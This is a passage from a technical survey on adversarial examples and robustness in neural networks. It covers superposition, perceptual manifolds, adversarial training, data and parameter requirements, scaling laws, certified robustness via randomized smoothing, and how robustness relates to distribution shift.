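The superposition hypothesis attributes adversarial vulnerability to layers representing more features than they have units. A layer with $m$ units can represent at most $m$ features in orthogonal directions. If most features are absent from most inputs, the network can represent many more by letting their directions overlap slightly. A feature of strength $a_i$ and direction $\vec f_i$ then also produces a false signal of $a_i\,\vec f_i\cdot\vec f_j$ for feature $j$. On normal inputs, only a few features are present at once, so the false signals are small and the network can suppress them with a threshold.

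An attacker can activate many features at once. Suppose 100 features share 20 dimensions and each pair overlaps by 0.2. If the attacker changes 99 of them by 0.05, choosing the signs so that the effects add up, each change adds 0.01 to the false signal for the remaining feature. Together they add 0.99, almost as much as if that feature were fully present.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* with small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They measured superposition as the number of features represented per dimension, and vulnerability as the reconstruction error after a perturbation 10% as long as an average input. Two interventions gave evidence of cause and effect:

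- They made features rarer in the training data, which increases superposition, and the networks generally became more vulnerable. The exception was a temporary improvement when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.
- They trained the networks on a mixture of normal and adversarial inputs. This lowered both vulnerability and superposition, and features in the ordinary networks interfered with each other about twice as much.

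Making features rarer changes the inputs used to test the network as well as the amount of superposition, so the first intervention does not isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should make networks look more robust, not less, and the second intervention supports them because it changes superposition without changing how often features occur. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

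On ResNet18, an image network trained on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis could perform only one of the two interventions, because nobody has a method for changing superposition directly in such a network, or even for measuring it. They therefore trained sparse autoencoders, the tool behind the persona features, on networks with different amounts of adversarial training. The more robust the network was, the more accurately an autoencoder with a given number of active features could reproduce its activity. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation.

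Non-robust features offer an alternative explanation. Adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile features, so a robust network may have fewer features to represent, which would also make its activity easier to reproduce. In the same study, a multi-step attack raised the average number of active features in the last layer examined from 126 to 351. Interference would cause this increase, but so could a perturbation that adds many faint, useful patterns.

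Superposition cannot be necessary for adversarial examples, because Szegedy and colleagues found them in a linear classifier, which has no hidden layer where features could share dimensions. It may still be the main cause in large networks. Superposition can also explain the relabelling experiment if the interfering features that a perturbation activates are useful for classification. To explain transfer, we must also assume that separately trained networks arrange their features in similar ways.

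### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at the whole set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. They call it the network's perceptual manifold for class $c$:

$$\mathrm{PM}=\{\,x\in[0,1]^D:\ p(c\mid x)>0.9\,\}$$

Here $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the class. To sample from this set, they start from an image of random noise and change it step by step to raise the probability of the class, stopping as soon as it exceeds 0.9. They then measure how many directions the samples vary in. If $v_j$ is the variance in direction $j$, the participation ratio is

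$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_jv_j\big)^2}{\sum_jv_j^2}$$

It equals 3 for equal variance in three directions and none elsewhere, and 2 if the three variances are 4, 1 and 1.

For a network with 94.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and no robustness, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For natural images of one class it was about 10, or about 20 when estimated from the distances between neighbouring samples. For CLIP, the set had more than 135,000 dimensions out of 150,528, and a prompt of meaningless letters produced a set with as many dimensions as "a photo of a bedroom" did. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently recognise a cat in exponentially more images than people do. Since these images fill so much of the space, every image of a dog must lie close to one that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

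They make the link between dimension and distance precise with a simple model. Suppose the set is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre, and $R$ is the root mean square of its radii. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac d6}-R\Big\}^2$$

The formula follows because two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. In the $D-d$ directions where the ellipsoid has no extent, this difference remains in full. In the other $d$ directions, the image is about $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre, and the ellipsoid extends $R$ towards it, leaving a distance of about $\sqrt{d/6} - R$.

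For radii spread evenly between 6 and 30, $R$ is about 19.3. With $D=3{,}072$, the formula gives a squared distance of 509 for a 20-dimensional ellipsoid, about the same as between two random images. For a full-dimensional ellipsoid it gives 11, which is too low because the formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere; Salvatore and colleagues' simulation gives about 50. But an attacker who may change each value by up to 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, can move an image a squared distance of at most 3. The model therefore shows the right trend, but its distances are larger than those at which real attacks succeed.

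The theory predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional sets that lie farther from a random image. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for the network with no robustness to about 250 for the most robust ones, and the squared distance rose from near zero to about 600. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the sets for horse, dog and deer had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80, and samples from them looked like those animals. In almost all other cases, the samples looked like noise.

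### Cause or restatement

These correlations are striking, but high dimension may be another way of describing fragility rather than its cause, because the sampling method creates part of the connection. Each search starts from random noise, which has a participation ratio of 3,072. If a network is so fragile that a tiny change turns noise into a confident "cat", the search stops close to where it began. The samples then still vary like noise, so their participation ratio stays close to 3,072. The result for the meaningless CLIP prompt fits this explanation, because the participation ratio depends so little on the concept.

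The ellipsoid formula does not show that dimension is the cause either. A full-dimensional ellipsoid with $R=1$ would be at a squared distance of 468, almost as far away as a 20-dimensional one. A set must be large as well as high-dimensional to be close to everything, and Salvatore and colleagues chose the radii to match the estimated volume of a fragile network's set. Strictly speaking, the dimension doesn't differ between networks. A network's output changes continuously, so every image it confidently calls a cat is surrounded by a small ball of images that it also confidently calls cats. The set therefore has all 3,072 dimensions in robust networks too, and the participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread.

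The comparison with people has a similar problem, because the figure of 10 to 20 describes collections of photographs, not every image a person would recognise. People still see a cat in a photograph with faint noise added, so the set of images they recognise as cats also extends in every direction.

Salvatore and colleagues have evidence that goes beyond the sampling method. Starting from natural images instead of noise gave similar distances, and the recognisable animals show that the most robust networks differ from fragile ones in more than the length of the search. But adversarial training, the dominant defence, could have lowered both the dimension and the robust error. An experiment could test whether high dimension itself causes robust error by penalising it during training without adversarial examples. If robust accuracy rose, this would be good evidence that it does, provided that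 the penalty did not simply push the decision boundaries away from the data.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Several of these explanations can be true together. Near-linearity explains how many tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the output, and a high input dimension lets the attacker make more of them. Neither determines which patterns the changes alter, so both are compatible with non-robust features and with superposition. The size and shape of a perceptual manifold may result from all these mechanisms.

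Non-robust features and superposition can also occur in the same network, but they imply different remedies for adversarial vulnerability. Giving a network enough capacity to represent every feature separately should make it robust if superposition is the cause, but if the cause lies in the data, the network will remain vulnerable as long as fragile features help it predict the label. Artificial tasks show that each mechanism can cause vulnerability by itself. The averaging classifier of Tsipras and colleagues has a separate weight for every feature and is still vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis's small networks are trained to reproduce their input features, so there are no misleading shortcuts to learn, yet they become more vulnerable as superposition increases.

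An experiment that varied both factors could measure how much each contributes. Researchers would generate images from a known list of features and vary separately whether faint features predict the label and whether the network has room to represent every feature without overlap. They would measure the robust error in all four combinations and repeat the relabelling experiment in each. If a network without that room became robust once faint features no longer predicted the label, the data would be the main cause. If extra room made the network robust while faint features still predicted the label, superposition would be the main cause. Any vulnerability left after both changes would have to come from something else, such as the fragility of random networks before training.

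The result would apply directly only to the artificial images. To extend it to a network like ResNet18, someone would first have to find a way to change superposition without changing the data or the rest of the training. Predicting the network's robust error would also require knowing how much each mechanism contributes in that network, and none of the five explanations yet provides such a figure.

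## What adversarial robustness costs and what can be guaranteed

Engineers can make networks less vulnerable to adversarial examples by training on them, even without knowing why such examples exist. These networks take longer to train and are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Theorists have proved how much data and how many weights robustness requires in simplified settings, but the best forecasts of robust error for real networks come from fitted curves.

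### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to minimise the average loss on the training examples. In adversarial training, an opponent first changes each example to make the loss as large as possible:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this formulation to derive methods for both attack and defence. Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it. They start from a small random perturbation and repeat the step

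$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_xL)\big)$$

where clipping brings any value that has moved by more than $\varepsilon$ back to the limit. For CIFAR-10, the usual settings are $\varepsilon=8/255$, $\alpha=2/255$ and ten steps. These ten steps make each update of the weights about nine times as expensive as in ordinary training, as Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024).

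The table gives accuracies from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020). Restricted ImageNet contains only some of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset and largest change per pixel value | Ordinary training: clean / attacked | Adversarial training: clean / attacked | Adversarial training: attacked training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.5% / 86.0% | 99.5% / 98.0% | 99.9% |
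| SVHN, 0.031 | 95.9% / 2.7% | 91.7% / 54.2% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 93.8% / 0% | 83.5% / 43.5% | 93.5% |
| Restricted ImageNet, 0.005 | 93.5% / 7.9% | 90.3% / 82.3% | 90.5% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raises accuracy under attack from zero to 43.5% but lowers ordinary accuracy by ten percentage points. The trained network's accuracy under attack is 50 points lower on new images than on its training images, where it reaches 93.5%, while its ordinary accuracy is only 16 points lower.

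Networks trained normally can often fit every training label without much increase in test error. In adversarial training, however, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that fitting the training set too closely greatly reduced robust accuracy on new images, an effect called robust overfitting. It occurred on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and for two ways of measuring the size of a perturbation. Double descent also appeared in these networks but did not explain the effect. None of the remedies they tried, including regularisation and data augmentation, was much better by itself than stopping training early.

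*Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and Cao, 2024) proves that robust overfitting is avoidable in principle. If the classes are well separated and the perturbations are small enough, infinitely many large networks have almost no adversarial training error and good robust accuracy on new data. The proof constructs such networks explicitly but does not show that gradient descent finds them.

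### More data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) suggested that datasets large enough for ordinary learning may be too small for robust learning, and proved this for an artificial task. In this task, the label $y$ is $\pm1$, and the input is normally distributed around $y\theta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates. The vector $\theta$ has length $\sqrt d$, and $\sigma$ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$.

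Under these conditions, a single labelled example is enough for high ordinary accuracy. Suppose $d=10{,}000$, $\sigma=5$ and every coordinate of $\theta$ is $1$ or $-1$. A linear classifier can use the one training input, multiplied by its label, as its weights $w$. The noise in each weight is five times as large as the signal, but its effects mostly cancel when the classifier adds up the coordinates of a new input, so it labels more than 99.9% of new inputs correctly.

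The score in favour of the correct label averages about 10,000. An opponent who can move each coordinate by 0.25 can make all these effects reduce that score, by a total of $0.25\sum_i|w_i|\approx10{,}200$. Robust accuracy is therefore about 50%, the same as for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

Averaging several examples reduces the noise in the weights. With three examples, robust accuracy rises to about 99%. If the input has 100 million coordinates and $\sigma$ is 50, one example still gives more than 99.9% ordinary accuracy, but about 120 are needed for 99% robust accuracy. In general, Schmidt and colleagues proved that the number of examples required for robust learning satisfies

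$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\ \le\ n\ \le\ c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

for constants $c$ and $c'$ and a wide range of perturbation sizes up to 1/4. The lower limit applies to every learning algorithm, including nonlinear ones. With fewer examples, no algorithm can do noticeably better than 50% robust accuracy on average over random choices of $\theta$.

The gap can disappear in a second task, where each coordinate of the input is $1$ or $-1$ and matches the class pattern slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to $1$ or $-1$ removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is enough. Most pixels in MNIST are nearly black or nearly white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that adding such a rounding step to an ordinary network made it almost as robust as the best networks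 of the time against changes of up to 0.1. The amount of data needed for robustness therefore depends on the distribution and on whether the architecture suits it, as it does for ordinary generalisation.

The additional examples may not need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into wrong answers on unperturbed inputs and answers that change under perturbation. Training on unlabelled images can reduce the second part, because checking whether an answer changes does not require knowing the right one. Training this way improved robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes much of the difficulty on real images to the amount of training data.

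### More weights

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on the size of networks that are both smooth and fitted closely to noisy data. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. A small Lipschitz constant means that a small perturbation cannot change the output much. The theorem has four assumptions:

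- The $n$ training pairs are independent draws from one distribution, with $d$-dimensional inputs and labels between −1 and 1.
- The labels contain noise, so that even someone who knew the distribution would have an average squared error of $\sigma^2>0$. The function fits the training labels more closely than this, with an average squared error of at most $\sigma^2-\tau$.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with Lipschitz constant $L$ rarely differs from its average by much more than $L/\sqrt d$. A mixture of such distributions is also allowed.
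- The function has $p$ adjustable weights. Their size is at most polynomial in $n$ and $d$, and a small change in them changes the function only slightly.

With high probability, every such function then satisfies, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are random, with $1$ and $-1$ equally likely. By isoperimetry, the values of a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ that is fixed in advance cluster around one average, so either the inputs where it equals $1$ or those where it equals $-1$ have a probability of at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. The chance that it fits all $n$ points is therefore at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a class with $p$ weights contains roughly $e^p$ functions that differ noticeably. The chance that any of them fits is at most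 about $e^{p-nd/L^2}$, which is tiny unless $p$ is at least $nd/L^2$. For a constant $L$, fitting the data therefore requires about $nd$ weights, whereas about $n$ would be enough without the smoothness condition.

MNIST has $n = 60{,}000$ training images of $d = 784$ pixels, so $nd$ is about 47 million. Because handwritten digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, Bubeck and Sellke replace $d$ with an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives roughly one to ten million weights. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached about 95% at three million. The prediction has roughly the right order of magnitude, though Bubeck and Sellke call it highly speculative.

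For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke multiply 14 million images by an effective dimension of a few thousand and get 10 to 100 billion weights. The robustly trained networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion, so they suggest these networks may have been too small. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. With that figure, the product is 560 million, and some of those networks were large enough. Using the usual training set of 1.28 million images would lower both estimates of the required size by a factor of eleven.

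*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to other kinds of data and to functions with several outputs. It also states the original version with explicit constants, which requires $n\tau^2\ge4{,}096\ln(16/\delta)$ for a failure probability of $\delta$. Bubeck and Sellke suggest a noise level $\sigma^2$ of a couple of percent for MNIST. Since $\tau$ cannot exceed $\sigma^2$, a noise level of 0.02 and 95% confidence would require at least 59 million training examples, so the theorem with these constants would not cover MNIST.

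Even where the law applies, having enough weights does not make a network robust on new data. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function that places a small smooth bump at each training point, with height equal to the point's label. The function fits every label with only $n(d+1)$ numbers, and its Lipschitz constant does not grow with $n$ or $d$, so the law is nearly the best possible. But when the inputs lie on a high-dimensional sphere, almost every new input falls outside all the bumps, where the function outputs zero whatever the label. The law concerns training error and smoothness, and Bubeck and Sellke say that how these relate to robust error on new data is an open problem.

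An engineer can also avoid the law by stopping training when the error reaches the noise level, before the network fits the noise. The law's assumption of a close fit then no longer holds. Bubeck and Sellke point out that this matches the benefit of early stopping that Rice and colleagues found. Training a large network and then compressing it into a small one does not avoid the law, because the small network must satisfy almost the same inequality.

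### Less accuracy on ordinary inputs

In an artificial task designed by Tsipras and colleagues, no classifier can have both very high ordinary accuracy and high robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Yang and colleagues argue that this does not hold for photographs. For several datasets, they measured how far each image is from the closest training image of a different class, taking distance as the largest difference in any pixel value.

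| Dataset | Smallest distance within training set | Smallest distance from test to training set | Usual perturbation limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures exclude a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. In every row, the distance is more than twice the perturbation limit, which is enough for a robust classifier to exist. Suppose every possible picture of a cat is at least $2r$ from every possible picture of a dog, and a classifier chooses the class with the nearest possible picture. If an attacker moves a picture of a cat by less than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from a picture of a cat and more than $r$ from every picture of a dog, so the classifier is always right. For CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance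 is 0.106, more than three times the usual limit.

Both theorems are correct, but they make different assumptions about the data. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the bell curves of the two classes overlap, so no distance separates them. Yang and colleagues have good evidence that the classes in these photograph datasets do not overlap. But building their classifier would require knowing every possible image of a cat or dog, and an engineer has only a sample. Tsipras and colleagues had also anticipated part of this reply. They argue that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, the best networks may still get some of their accuracy from fragile features, and would lose it if training prevented them from using those features.

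The size of the trade-off varies with the dataset and the method. Yang and colleagues tested two networks on MNIST, and the larger one had slightly higher ordinary accuracy with TRADES, a robust training method, than with ordinary training (99.59% against 99.51%). On CIFAR-10, robust training lowered ordinary accuracy by eight to eleven points, but dropout, which randomly switches off units, raised the robust accuracy of one TRADES network from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering its ordinary accuracy. This supports the view that the trade-off comes partly from current training methods.

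More training data does not necessarily reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy from adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy on MNIST when they used few training images, but reduced it when they used the whole dataset. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved for two simple kinds of data that more examples can widen the gap in ordinary error between adversarially trained and standard models. They also calculated when, if ever, further examples start to narrow the gap again.

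### More computation

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the first scaling laws for adversarial training that take data quality into account. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10. The loss followed the Chinchilla formula, with images in place of tokens, except that the constants $E$ and $B$ depended on how closely the artificial images resembled real ones. The fitted curve accurately predicted the loss on two collections of images left out of the fit. It also showed that earlier researchers had used networks too large for their computing budget. With the same budget, a network of 79 million weights had a robust accuracy one percentage point higher than the previous best network of its type, which had 267 million.

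The largest network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained classified 93.68% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, with the usual limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value. The previous leader on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, had reached 71.07%. The best published figure in 2018 was about 47%.

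According to the fitted curve, robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, however large the network and dataset become. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors common in 2024. That is about a billion times as much computation as the record network used, and the curve could easily be wrong that far beyond the data.

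To test the predicted ceiling, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 perturbed test images their best network had misclassified. On average, they classified 64% of these images correctly. If we assume that people would classify the other 7,371 correctly, human accuracy is 90.46%, very close to the ceiling. Neither people nor GPT-4 could reliably recognise the original class in 727 of the images, and many of these clearly showed an object of a different class. Without those 727 images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5%.

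This also weakens the argument from separated classes. Real photographs of cats and dogs may be far apart, but a perturbation within the limit can make a photograph of one animal look to people like another. A classifier that still gives the original label is then robust by definition, but its label no longer matches what people see. The study was small, and the attack had selected the images to fool the network, so the 90% figure does not measure how well people would do against an attack designed for them.

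Of the results on robust error, these scaling laws come closest to passing the four tests for a predictive theory, because they predict the error before anyone trains the network. But they cover only one dataset, one family of architectures and one kind of attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gives a simpler formula for many kinds of image network, in which the success rate of attacks falls by 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights. This success rate is an average over random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, so it is not a worst-case robust error. The formula also cannot hold above about 35 billion weights, because it gives a negative success rate there.

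### Language models

Researchers have no standard measure of perturbation size for text comparable to the largest change in a pixel value for images. They study perturbations ranging from spelling mistakes to prompts that an attacker has optimised, and how much larger models help depends on which kind they test.

*FLUKE* (2025) measured how often small changes to the wording of mathematics problems affected three Llama 3.1 models. The scores are percentages, and a lower score means a more robust model.

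| Change | 8 billion weights | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Punctuation | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Negation | 22 | 17 | 18 |
| Average of eleven changes | 10.4 | 3.8 | 5.4 |

The 70-billion-weight model was much more robust than the smallest one, but the largest model was slightly less robust on average than the middle one. Negation remained difficult at every size. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) split the same text into unusual tokens. On mathematics problems in several languages, the relative loss of accuracy fell from 14.65% to 10.84% as models grew from 4 to 14 billion weights, and most of the improvement came below 8 billion.

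These changes resemble distribution shift more than an attack, because they are not chosen to cause the greatest harm. For deliberate attacks, *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much an attacker achieves per unit of computation against Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. Between the smallest and the largest model, this fell by a factor of 19.7 for an attack that uses gradients to search for harmful prompts, but only by a factor of 2.6 for a collection of ready-made prompts. The largest model has 14 times as many weights as the smallest, so it takes roughly 14 times as much computation to run. Much of the 19.7-fold drop may therefore reflect this extra computation rather than better resistance to the attack.

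Other results disagree about whether larger models are more or less robust. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested reward models, which score the answers of other language models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. The 3-billion-weight model was generally the most robust, and inserting misleading sentences worked better against larger models. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) tested 21 models that learned a task from examples in the prompt, some of which an adversary had altered. Larger models were generally more robust, though one with 3 billion weights tolerated slightly more interference than one with 7 billion. Models with less than 70% accuracy on unaltered prompts had almost no robustness at any size, so part of the trend may reflect whether a model can do the task.

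*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) summarises work by Howe and colleagues, who found that larger language models tend to be more robust, but that the effect is weak. The trend with size is clearer after adversarial training, though mostly for the type of attack used in training. No one has yet found a scaling law for the robustness of language models that holds across attacks.

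### Certificates from random noise

All the robust accuracies above were measured using attacks, so a better attack could lower them. Attackers have defeated many published defences by adapting their methods to the particular defence. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the answer for a given input.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) obtains certificates for large networks by adding noise. Its smoothed classifier makes many copies of the input, adds independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer.

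Suppose the network answers "cat" with probability $p>\frac12$ on noisy copies of an image $x$. An opponent adds a perturbation $\delta$, which moves the centre of the noise from $x$ to $x+\delta$. We know nothing about the network except $p$, so we have to consider the network that would lose the most "cat" answers. It turns out to have a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, with all the "cat" inputs on the side the noise is moving away from. For this network, the probability of "cat" falls to

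$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where $\|\delta\|_2$ is the ordinary length of the perturbation. The probability stays above one half, and the answer stays "cat", as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2<R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

For example, suppose $\sigma=0.5$ and the network classifies 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies as "cat". With 99.9% confidence, $p$ is at least 0.897, so the certified radius is $0.5\times1.265=0.63$. An attacker then cannot alter the answer by changing a single pixel value by up to 161 of the 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 values by up to 5 levels each. But the usual attack on CIFAR-10 can change all 3,072 values by 8 levels, which gives a perturbation of length 1.74, well outside the certified radius.

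Larger radii require more noise, which makes images harder to recognise. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet images.

| Certified radius | Correct and certified | Correct without perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Each certificate took 110 seconds. The number of noisy copies also limits the radius. Even 100,000 identical answers do not prove that $p$ is 1, so they allow a radius of at most about $3.8\sigma$.

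Because the certificate holds for any network, it does not explain which networks are robust. It uses only one fact about the network, the probability $p$, which has to be measured for each image after training and cannot be calculated from the architecture and training data. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier, so the original network may still be easy to fool. A missing certificate does not prove that an adversarial example exists, because the actual network may be much more robust than the worst network with the same $p$.

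For a new photograph without a label, a certificate proves only that small perturbations will not change the answer, which may still be wrong. Cohen and colleagues prove that no region beyond a ball of radius $R$ can be certified from the class probabilities alone. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other kinds of noise that give regions of different shapes, but also a series of negative results about smoothing.

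Forecasting the share of certified images before training requires predicting how often the network will recognise each image under heavy noise. Cohen and colleagues train their networks on images with the same noise, so this is a question of ordinary generalisation, which existing theories cannot yet predict reliably.

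## How the three properties are related and what a joint theory must explain

Networks that are more accurate on held-out data are usually also more accurate after a natural distribution shift, but accuracy is a poor guide to error under adversarial perturbation. Training against small perturbations protects a network from some shifts but not others. A joint theory would have to explain why these relationships hold in some cases and not in others. The few frameworks that cover more than one property require someone to specify in advance which changes to expect.

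### Several properties measured on the same networks

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions, including attacks, artificial corruptions and natural shifts. To separate robustness from ordinary accuracy, they fitted an accuracy line $\beta$ to ordinarily trained networks and measured how far any other network $f$ lies above it:

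$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_D(f)\big)$$

A network's effective robustness is how far its accuracy after a distribution shift exceeds the accuracy predicted by a line fitted to other networks' accuracies before and after the shift. If the line predicts 69% after the shift for networks with 80% ordinary accuracy, and one such network reaches 75%, its effective robustness is six percentage points.

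Resistance to attacks was almost uncorrelated with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, the repetition of the original data collection. The correlation was −0.05, compared with 0.24 for resistance to artificial corruptions. Adversarially trained networks were above the line on video frames, by an average of 6.7 points on one of two collections. That test resembles an attack because it scores each network on the worst of about 20 neighbouring frames that look almost identical. But adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy, and adversarially trained ResNet-50s were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than ordinary ones. The clearest benefit was on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, where one adversarially trained network was 22.7 points above the line and 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

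Only larger and more varied training sets helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case, the drop in accuracy on ImageNet-V2 shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains why robustness to attacks carries over to some changes and not to others. If no perturbation of a given length can change a network's answer, random noise of that length cannot change it either. But a new camera or background changes an image in ways that perturbation length does not capture, so robustness to small perturbations does not limit how much accuracy can fall.

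Standard accuracy does not reliably predict accuracy under adversarial attack either. Miller and colleagues note that networks trained in the ordinary way have little or no adversarial robustness, whatever their accuracy, while several other training methods provide some. However, *RobustBench* (2020) reports that networks with higher accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 also tend to have higher accuracy under attack on shifted versions of the dataset.

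### Networks adapted to new tasks

Adversarially trained networks often adapt to a new task better than standard networks do, even though they are less accurate on the task they were first trained on. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) adapted ImageNet networks to 12 other image datasets. They tried both training only a linear classifier on the network's fixed features and retraining every weight.

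| New task | Fixed features: ordinary / robust | All weights retrained: ordinary / robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% / 95.5% | 97.7% / 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% / 81.2% | 86.2% / 89.2% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% / 44.2% | 86.2% / 86.3% |
| Flowers | 91.8% / 92.1% | 97.1% / 96.9% |

Among networks with the same robustness, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to be more accurate on CIFAR-10 after retraining. Across six architectures, ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy for strongly robust networks and 79% for ordinary ones. But in one of those architectures, the robust network was slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10 than the ordinary one (96.0% against 95.6%), even though it was much less accurate on ImageNet (41.0% against 61.0%).

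These results do not show that adversarial training protects against distribution shift, because the networks received labelled examples of the new task. The best perturbation size varied by a factor of about ten between datasets. Salman and colleagues suspect that tasks with fine details need smaller perturbations during training, since a network trained to ignore small changes may also ignore those details. When they reduced all the images to the same low resolution, the results became much more similar across datasets, which supports this explanation.

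More recent work with pretrained networks also finds that the three properties do not always improve together. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 231 models from a vision transformer trained on 14 million images. On Caltech-256, a set of everyday objects, ordinary accuracy rose to about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy under a weak attack, which could change each pixel value by up to 1/255, peaked at about 25% around step 400 and then fell to about 10%. In a separate test, they fine-tuned models on one style of image and tested them on others. Accuracy on the other styles closely followed ordinary accuracy.

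Li and colleagues explain the loss of robustness with a theoretical argument based on the weak features described by Tsipras and colleagues. They conclude that updating every weight lets a network reach high accuracy with weaker features. In their formula, however, a full update doubles each weight, which leaves all the classifier's answers unchanged. The measured decline is real, but this argument does not explain it.

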